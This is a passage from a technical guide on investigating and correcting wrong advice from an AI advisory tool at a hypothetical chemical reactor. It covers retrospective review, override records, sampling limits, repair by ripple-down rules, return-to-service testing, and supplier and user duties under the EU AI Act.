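Reviewers need evidence that the corrected system works before they rerun anything on it. In 1979 the NRC asked plants to solve test problems with their replacement programs and compared the answers with solutions from Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brookhaven also solved a real piping problem from each affected plant, and NRC staff read parts of the program code.

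Even a reliable rerun doesn't show which old advice was wrong. In the hypothetical example, the corrected system gives no advice on a fast temperature rise with the new catalyst, so the rerun produces no advice for any of the 120 cases. A chemist has to determine what happened in each case, using data that came from neither the tool nor the suspect thermometer, such as the cooling water temperature and the laboratory analysis of the batch. The chemist should judge each case before seeing the tool's diagnosis, because reviewers are also susceptible to automation bias. If the data are inconclusive, the site should treat the rise as real.

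The data also have to describe the plant as it is, because even a correct program gives a wrong answer if a pipe support isn't where the drawing shows it. The NRC told plants to recalculate using the piping as built, and followed this in July with a second bulletin, *Seismic Analyses for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979).

Nine of the 114 accepted cases were real temperature excursions, and two of those exceeded the maximum temperature the vessel was designed for. Both times the trip cut the feed, but the liquid already in the vessel kept reacting. The shift crew had recorded both as false trips caused by a bad thermometer.

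Reviewers should rank the cases by whether they can still cause harm, however bad the advice was.

| Decisions | Number | Can harm still occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, vessel exceeded its design temperature | 2 | Yes, the vessel may be weaker and is still in use |
| Accepted, real rise below that limit | 7 | Possibly, if repeated heating has damaged seals or instruments |
| Accepted, sensor fault confirmed | 105 | Unlikely, if someone repaired the sensor |
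| Overridden | 6 | Unlikely, but the reasons are useful evidence |
| Tests of the trip at half the previous frequency | 1 | Yes, until the site reverses the decision |

The last row is not one of the 120 recommendations, so reviewers who searched only the advice log would have missed it. It ranks near the top because a fault in the trip could now stay hidden for twice as long. The two overheated cases rank first, and the site should act on them without waiting for the rest of the review.

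Five of the six overridden cases were also real, which makes 14 real rises in 120, or about 12%. That is below the 34% expected from a tenfold increase in real rises. It is also below the 22% at which stopping becomes cheaper on average, which might support the rule, but that threshold assumes the trip can be trusted to limit the damage. In the two worst cases the trip worked and the vessel overheated anyway, so the rule can't rely on the trip as a backup.

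### Six warnings that nobody collected

Each of the six operators recorded a reason for the override, but nobody read the six reasons together. This is probably common. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that process plants log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. It also found that the way a gas production company recorded such data made it hard to analyse.

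If the hypothetical operators overrode 1% of the tool's other advice, 120 recommendations at that rate would lead to about one override, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 700. A monthly count of overrides for each rule would eventually have drawn attention to this rule.

A site shouldn't wait for statistics. If two operators write "cooling water too warm for a sensor fault" about the same rule, they have already described the problem. Suppose the first override came in April, before seven of the nine accepted excursions, and the cooling-water data showed that the operator was right. A site that investigated every override that plant data later supported could have withdrawn the rule that month and probably prevented those seven excursions.

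The maintenance records also contained a warning. After each of the nine excursions, a technician tested the thermometer and recorded "no fault found". One such entry means little because some faults are intermittent, but nine for the same rule would have been hard to ignore if anyone had compared the records with the tool's diagnoses.

Override records can't replace the wider search, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. In the hypothetical case, the operators caught 5 of the 14 real rises and followed the advice in the other 9.

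### What a clean sample leaves open

The other 1,680 recommendations came from rules that the correction didn't change, so rerunning them on the corrected system would give the same results. They could still be wrong for other reasons, such as the outdated vibration limits for the pump. Checking all of them by hand would take months, so the site checks a random sample of 300 and finds no errors.

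Finding no errors in the 300 sampled cases is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out faulty advice in the rest of the 1,680. If a fraction p of the advice is faulty, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Statisticians often approximate this limit as 3/n, here 3/300. The site can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the advice is faulty, or about 17 cases. A more exact calculation, which allows for the sample being nearly a fifth of the total, gives about 15.

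Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 17 to about 21. The site can test the reviewers by including a few of the known bad cases without telling them.

Whether 17 undetected errors are acceptable depends on the harm they could cause. Suppose 40 of the 1,680 recommendations concerned restarting after a trip or bypassing a protection, where one mistake could kill someone. A random sample of 300 would include only about 7 of those 40. If one of the 40 was faulty, the sample would have an 82% chance of missing it, and all 17 errors could be among the 33 that nobody checked. The site therefore has to review all 40. Sampling is suitable for advice where an error would lose an hour of production.

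If only one of the 1,680 cases is faulty, the site would have to check 1,596 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so a slightly larger sample won't solve this.

### The decision and the remaining hazard

Reviewers have to judge each past decision by what the person knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time, and assess any remaining hazard separately, using everything known now. An operator who followed the advice in August, with no reason to doubt it, made a reasonable decision, but the vessel may still be damaged. Another operator may have made a poor decision by continuing to feed the vessel without reading any of the instruments, but left no hazard behind because the thermometer really was faulty.

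If reviewers combine the two judgements, they are likely to get one of them wrong. A manager who concludes that nobody did anything wrong in August may see no need to inspect the vessel. If people expect to be blamed whenever the outcome is bad, they will be slow to report the cases that most need attention.

In 1979, the NRC closed the reactors because of the hazard, without having to show that anyone had been careless. It acknowledged that part of the industry had accepted the designers' way of adding loads when the plants were designed, but called the method clearly unacceptable by current standards. A separate inspection considered whether the delay in reporting the error had broken the law.

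Reassessing a past decision with current knowledge can also show that it was acceptable. The recalculation at Beaver Valley used a more realistic model of how the soil and buildings move together, because the original method had exaggerated the buildings' movement. Many supports passed only after engineers removed a load included in the original design, as the current engineering code allowed. This may have been sound, but reviewers under pressure to restart a plant could keep relaxing assumptions until everything passed. It would be safer to report two results for each case, one with only the fault corrected and one with every assumption updated.

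### When the records are gone

Reassessing past decisions depends on records, and the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a high-risk system's logs may be too short for advice whose errors take years to appear. If an engineer accepts a system's advice to inspect a vessel every four years in January 2027, the site could delete the log in July 2027 and not open the vessel until January 2031. If the advice was wrong, the error could still affect safety for three and a half years after the log was deleted.

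A better rule is to keep each record for as long as the decision is in force, and for some time afterwards. Even at one megabyte each, the hypothetical system's 1,800 records would fit on a cheap memory stick. Operators may have better reason to object than storage costs, since a permanent record of everything they accepted or rejected could be used in their appraisals. To address this, the site can store names separately and restrict who may link them to the records.

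CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce, even where regulations require one. For a retrospective review, each record needs everything investigators would copy after an event, plus the person's reason for the decision and what later proved true. Sites are most likely to omit the last of these because someone has to add it days or months later. The log for the hypothetical reactor also needed the name of the catalyst, but people who hadn't thought to include the catalyst in the rule were unlikely to log it, so reviewers would have to get it from purchase and batch records.

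Reviewers can sometimes use other records to fill a gap in the tool's log. If the log for March is gone but the plant's archive still has the temperatures and coolant flows, they can search the archive for times when the temperature rose fast while coolant flow was normal. Those readings are enough to work out what the screen showed if the tool used a written rule, but not if it used a language model. In either case, reviewers may not be able to recover the operator's reasons.

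If nothing can fill the gap, the site should assume that the fault affected the missing cases. The NRC did this in 1979, when it judged it prudent to assume a widespread problem at the five reactors until the recalculations were complete. The clean sample of 300 came only from surviving records, so it is not evidence that the missing cases were sound. Logs may be most likely to fail during a major upset, when the software is handling hundreds of alarms at once and bad advice could do the most harm.

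## How the consequences and the system are corrected

By the end of the review, staff at the hypothetical site know that two vessels overheated, that technicians test the trip half as often as they used to, and that the rule behind both problems is still wrong. An engineer could edit the rule in ten minutes, but the edit would not repair any damage to the vessels or make up for the reduced testing of the trip. A busy manager might still consider the matter closed once the rule is fixed.

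The site has three corrections to make, and completing one doesn't complete the others.

| Correction | In the hypothetical example | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Make the plant safe | Take the overheated vessels out of use, test the trip, limit the feed | Nobody relies on equipment in an unknown condition |
| Revise past decisions | Work out again how often to test the trip | Someone has made each decision again with the right facts |
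| Repair the system | Correct the rule and the plant data | The tool passes its tests for return to service |

The repair can wait longest, because the plant can run on its fallback without the tool.

### Making the plant safe

The two worst excursions happened in different vessels, so the site takes both out of use until an inspector has examined them. Overheated steel can bulge, crack or soften, so the inspector measures each vessel's diameter, looks for cracks and tests the hardness of the metal. The site may then return a vessel to service, run it at a lower pressure, or scrap it. After the seven milder excursions, the site replaces the seals, which costs less than proving that the old ones are sound.

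Any reactor that keeps running with the new catalyst needs an interim limit on its feed rate. Suppose the reaction can release 500 kilowatts at full feed and a normal coolant flow can remove at most 400. Heat release equals that maximum at 80% of full feed, so the site sets the limit at 60%, where the reaction releases 300 kilowatts and leaves a margin of 100. This assumes the liquid reacts as it arrives. Unreacted liquid that collects in the vessel can react all at once, however slowly the operator fed it, so a chemist also has to check for buildup.

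The site should write down what has to change before anyone can lift the limit. In this case the cooling has to change, because repairing the tool would improve its advice about a runaway but wouldn't remove any more heat.

### Making the decision again

Reversing a decision may not be enough to correct it. The trip's previous test frequency, for example, suited the original catalyst, so returning to it may leave the trip tested too rarely. Of the 120 rises in the review, 14 were real and 106 were sensor faults. At the old ratio of 5 real rises to 95 sensor faults, 106 faults would have been accompanied by between five and six real rises. Real rises are therefore about two and a half times as frequent as before.

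The average chance that a trip has an undetected fault is roughly proportional to the time between tests. If the site kept testing at the previous frequency, the trip would fail to respond to about two and a half times as many real rises as with the original catalyst. To bring that number back down, the site has to test the trip two and a half times as often as it did originally, or reduce the number of rises.

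Other decisions need the same treatment. If a site issued a welding permit based on an AI-drafted risk assessment that left out a gas line, it withdraws the permit and stops the work until someone has made a new assessment. If an engineer accepted a four-year inspection interval for a pressure vessel that should have been inspected after two, and three years have passed, the inspection is a year overdue. The site can lower the pressure in the vessel until an inspector can open it.

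### Decisions that cannot be undone

Some consequences are permanent. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists examples for critical infrastructure, including contaminated soil or water, the destruction of hard-to-replace specialised equipment, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct.

Bad advice can also, less obviously, prevent information from being collected. Suppose a hypothetical refinery vessel had walls 12 millimetres thick in 2027 and 9.6 millimetres thick at the next inspection, in 2031. The wall has lost 0.6 millimetres a year on average, and if the minimum is 8 millimetres, it has about 2.7 years left. But the refinery switched to a more corrosive crude oil in 2029. If all the loss came after that, the rate is 1.2 millimetres a year and the vessel has only about 1.3 years left. An inspection in 2029 would have shown how much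 of the loss came before the switch. Without one, the refinery has to assume the faster rate until it has another measurement.

A site that can't reverse a decision can still limit its consequences. For example, a company may have built a control room too close to a reactor because a hazard study missed a possible runaway reaction. It may be unable to move the building, but it can strengthen the walls, move the staff elsewhere or stop running that reaction. If workers breathed a toxic vapour because a tool had classed a gas alarm as spurious, the site can record who was there, tell them and arrange medical checks. These records are worth keeping long after engineers have repaired the tool.

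### Repairing the catalyst rule

Ripple-down rules are a method for correcting a knowledge base one failed case at a time. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* traces the method to Compton and colleagues' years maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. They argued that experts are poor at stating general rules but good at judging a particular case and justifying the judgement. The expert therefore adds an exception to a rule instead of rewriting it, and the software keeps the case that prompted the exception.

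On the hypothetical reactor, the repair would go like this:

1. The software finds the rule that gave the November advice and shows a chemist the case that originally justified it. In that case, the original catalyst was in use and a technician confirmed that the thermometer was faulty.
2. The software lists how the November case differs. The catalyst is new, the cooling water left the jacket 8°C warmer instead of 5°C, and it was a night shift.
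3. The chemist chooses the difference that justifies other advice and writes the exception: "If the catalyst is not the original one, pause the feed, keep the coolant on and check the cooling water."
4. The software runs the exception on the stored cases that the old rule handled. If the advice in any of them would change, the chemist has to narrow the exception or accept that the earlier advice was wrong.
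5. The software attaches the exception to the old rule and stores the November case with it.

In the basic version of the method, every case ends at exactly one rule, so an exception can change the advice only in cases that used to end at the rule above it. The reactor's other three rules are unaffected. If the chemist had added a separate rule to an ordinary list, both rules would have applied in November, and the advice might have depended on their order.

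The chemist wrote "not the original one" rather than naming the new catalyst, so the exception will also apply to the next catalyst. The exception works only if the plant data list the right catalyst, which they didn't in November. The site should have the software read the catalyst's name from the batch record, since the next person could forget to type it in.

The check in step 4 catches only errors that the stored cases reveal. A chemist who chose "night shift" would have written a useless exception, but it would have passed if all the stored cases happened in daytime. Stored cases can preserve a mistake too. If the chemist also removed the advice to keep feeding a reactor with a suspect thermometer, the advice would change in the case that justified the rule, so the software would flag the change and the chemist would have to overrule it.

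### Does adding exceptions only treat the symptom?

Adding an exception for every failure can seem like a way to avoid the real problem, which is that the site had no procedure for telling anyone that the rules needed an update. An exception about catalysts won't help when the next change involves a pump. Critics also argue that a rule base full of exceptions becomes impossible to understand.

The first objection is correct, but the site still needs to add the exception to the rule now. It also needs to add the advisory system to its change form and name an owner for the rules.

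The second objection applies to conventional rule bases, where adding knowledge gets harder as the rule base grows because each new rule can interact with many others. Ripple-down rules avoid much of this difficulty by confining each correction to one place. Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method, logged its users' activity. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports that, in these logs, experts continued to add knowledge to a knowledge base for years.

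This is good evidence that experts can maintain such a system for a long time. But it comes from one company's product, and a count of additions doesn't show that the advice improved. The evidence also suggests that a knowledge base needs work for as long as it is in use, so a site that buys one should budget for an expert's time throughout.

Confining corrections can also mean repeating them. If the new catalyst affects the advice of three rules, an expert may have to add nearly the same exception to each, possibly only after each has failed. When several exceptions mention the same condition, someone should review every rule to see whether that condition affects it.

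Software can also warn of a gap before advice fails. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system flag cases beyond its competence and request help. A generally accurate system would only occasionally warn that its output needs checking. Such a system could have flagged the hypothetical reactor's first fast rise with the new catalyst, because the rule had never handled one, but it would have needed the catalyst's name, which the site hadn't entered.

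### Retraining a model or replacing a document

Developers usually correct a learned model by retraining it on newer data, because it has no rule they could add an exception to. Retraining can change many of the model's internal numbers at once, including those that produced correct advice.

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still make errors that the old model did not. If the old model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 past cases and the retrained one in 30, the retrained model may have corrected 40 of the old errors and made 20 new ones. Software engineers call these new errors regressions. They can be worse than the errors they replace, either because the cases are more dangerous or because operators have learned to trust the tool in those cases. Developers should therefore compare the two models case by case and have a specialist judge every difference.

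The new training data can also contain the old error. The hypothetical site's shift log lists several real temperature rises as sensor faults, so a model trained on it would learn the same mistake. The site has to correct those entries first, using the chemist's findings from the review. Even then, it has only 14 real rises with the new catalyst, which is very little training data.

Correcting a document collection can cause new errors even though the language model doesn't change. A search ranks documents against each other, so adding one can push another out of the results. Suppose the hypothetical site adds a clear new notice about the catalyst. The search may also return that notice for a second reactor that still uses the original catalyst, and the model may then recommend stopping that reactor for an ordinary sensor fault. Deleting the old sensor procedure could also cause a problem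 if it held the only instructions for replacing the thermometer. Someone should mark each document with the equipment and dates it covers, then ask the system a fixed set of questions before and after the change, several times each.

It is hard to say how often repairs to industrial advisory systems cause regressions. CISA recommends updating models with new plant data and validating them in simulated environments before use, but gives no rate. The closest measurement is from Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, where one language model failed once at its low-effort setting and never at its high-effort setting. This compares settings rather than testing a repair, and the one failure could be chance. A site therefore has to measure regressions in its own system after every change.

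### Tests before the tool returns

CISA advises operators to test an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant. For a repaired tool, the recorded cases provide much of the test material.

| Test | Result that supports return | Result that keeps the tool out |
|---|---|---|
| The November case | It recommends pausing the feed | Any other advice |
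| The 120 affected cases | It recommends a pause in all 14 real rises | One missed real rise |
| The 1,680 unaffected cases | The advice is unchanged, or a specialist approves the difference | A difference that nobody can explain |
| Silent running | It misses no hazard and gives a tolerable number of false alarms | A missed hazard, or missing or outdated inputs |
| Management of change | Someone who didn't make the repair approves it | No named owner for the rules |

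The repaired rule recommends a pause in all 120 affected cases, including the 106 that were sensor faults. A full stop costs £200,000, so stopping for those 106 faults would have cost £21.2 million over eight months. A ten-minute pause costs £5,000, or £530,000 for all 106, which is why the chemist wrote "pause" instead of "stop". If the cooling water turns out to be too warm, the operator keeps the feed off.

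Developers can adjust a tool until it gets every recorded case right, but those cases then no longer show how it will handle new ones. A site can reduce this problem by holding back some cases until the developers have finished, and by simulating temperature rises nobody has seen before.

During silent running, the tool receives live data and logs its advice, but operators don't see it. Reviewers then compare the advice with what happened. This works well for finding false alarms and broken data connections, but poorly for finding missed hazards, because real hazards are rare. At the rate in the review, three months would bring about 45 fast rises, of which only about 5 would be real. A tool that misses one real rise in ten would have a 59% chance of catching all five. Collecting the 29 faultless results needed to support a tenfold reduction in risk would take about 17 months, or longer while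 the feed limit makes real rises less frequent.

The repair should go through management of change like any other modification to the plant. The form records the tool's version, the reason for the change, the test results, the operators' training and the conditions for withdrawing the tool again. The approver needs the authority to refuse. If the tool fails a test, the site stays on its fallback, and if the supplier can't explain the failure, the site has little reason to set a date for another attempt.

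A tool that passes may still not be worth bringing back. CISA recommends asking whether an established technology would meet the need before adopting AI. On the hypothetical reactor, a better thermometer might remove most of the 106 false rises and leave the tool with little to diagnose. The agency is stricter about language models, stating that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. A site that follows this advice could let a repaired language model find documents for its engineers but not recommend what to do with the feed.

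### What the supplier must do under EU law

The EU AI Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the supplier, which it calls the provider. Under *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the user who reported it and inform the authorities.

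The duty to correct the system and inform its users depends on non-conformity, which isn't the same as wrong advice. The hypothetical supplier could argue that its rule was right for the catalyst described when the site bought the tool, so the system conformed and the site caused the problem. The site could reply that a tool for chemical plants should handle a change of catalyst, or at least warn that its rules were written for a particular one. Article 20 doesn't settle this, and the supplier's other customers might not be told about the problem while the two argue.

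The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days after the provider or user becomes aware of them. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

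The duty still applies when a person makes a decision between the AI's advice and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis because an AI system analysed a scan incorrectly. The guidance excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, and a supplier might argue that an operator's failure to override is such an error. That argument would be weak because the Act warns of automation bias, so following wrong advice is hardly unexpected.

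The threshold for harm is a bigger obstacle. Nobody was hurt at the hypothetical site, so a report would depend on property damage. Under the draft, damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If the inspector condemns one of the overheated vessels, the incident probably qualifies. The 15 days would then start when the supplier or site learns of it, perhaps months after the vessel overheated. If both vessels pass, the supplier may have nothing to report, even though its tool recommended feeding during 14 real rises.

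Under the draft, the site also has duties as the system's user. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider within 24 hours, as well as the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's obligations pass to the site.

Correcting a system immediately could destroy evidence, so during an investigation Article 73 forbids the provider from making changes that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data among these changes. A supplier can meet both duties by keeping an untouched copy, telling the authorities and only then editing the rule. The site can stop using the tool in the meantime.

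### Systems outside the reporting duty

Many industrial systems may fall outside this reporting. For AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, the draft limits reports under the AI Act to violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require operators to report serious disruptions. One of those laws requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. However, a report about a disrupted service may not identify the fault in the AI's advice, which another site would need to know to check its own tool.

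Machinery is a more recent exception. The 2025 draft applies Article 73 to machinery but not to products in another part of the same annex, such as motor vehicles. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery into that excluded part, as Mondaq explains. Unless the European Commission writes an equivalent reporting duty into the new machinery rules, suppliers of AI for machinery may have none under either law. Ståhl and Romani had asked for rules that let people trace and investigate failures, which is harder if nobody has to report them.

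The timing adds to the uncertainty. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu dates the reporting duty from 2 August 2026, while the same site ties Article 20 to the later dates for high-risk systems. The Act required the European Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but it did not publish the draft for consultation until that September.

The July amendment doesn't apply in Great Britain, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. British sites come under general health and safety law, which HSE says applies whatever the technology. They must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety and reduce those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE doesn't describe a separate duty to tell other sites about wrong AI advice.

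### Telling operators and other sites

The hypothetical site needs to tell its own operators first, including those who are on leave and contractors who never use the tool but rely on the shift log. They need to know which advice was wrong, which past log entries to distrust and what to do until the tool is back in service. The six who overrode the tool should also hear that the plant data supported five of them.

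Other sites are harder to reach. The supplier knows who its customers are, but the site usually doesn't. The supplier may stay quiet to avoid losing sales, and the site may stay quiet to avoid claims from the neighbours. Even a supplier that tells every customer won't reach plants that use a competitor's tool with the same gap. The duties in Articles 20 and 73 don't cover those plants, and a near miss like the one in November may not reach the authorities.

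A site can reduce this gap without waiting for a law by requiring the supplier, by contract, to pass on any confirmed error in its advice, including near misses. The site could alert plants that use other tools by sending an anonymous notice through a trade association or a regulator. HSE plans to investigate anonymised data feeds as a way to share data responsibly, though it doesn't mention errors in AI advice among their uses.

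The notice should describe the fault without tying it to a product, as the NRC did in 1979 when it asked plants about a calculation method rather than a program. For the hypothetical reactor, it could read: "A tool blamed fast temperature rises on a faulty sensor after a change of catalyst had made the reaction faster. Check any rule or model that assumes normal coolant flow is enough. Until then, pause the feed when the temperature rises fast." The notice needn't name the site, the supplier or the catalyst, and an engineer elsewhere could act on it the same day.
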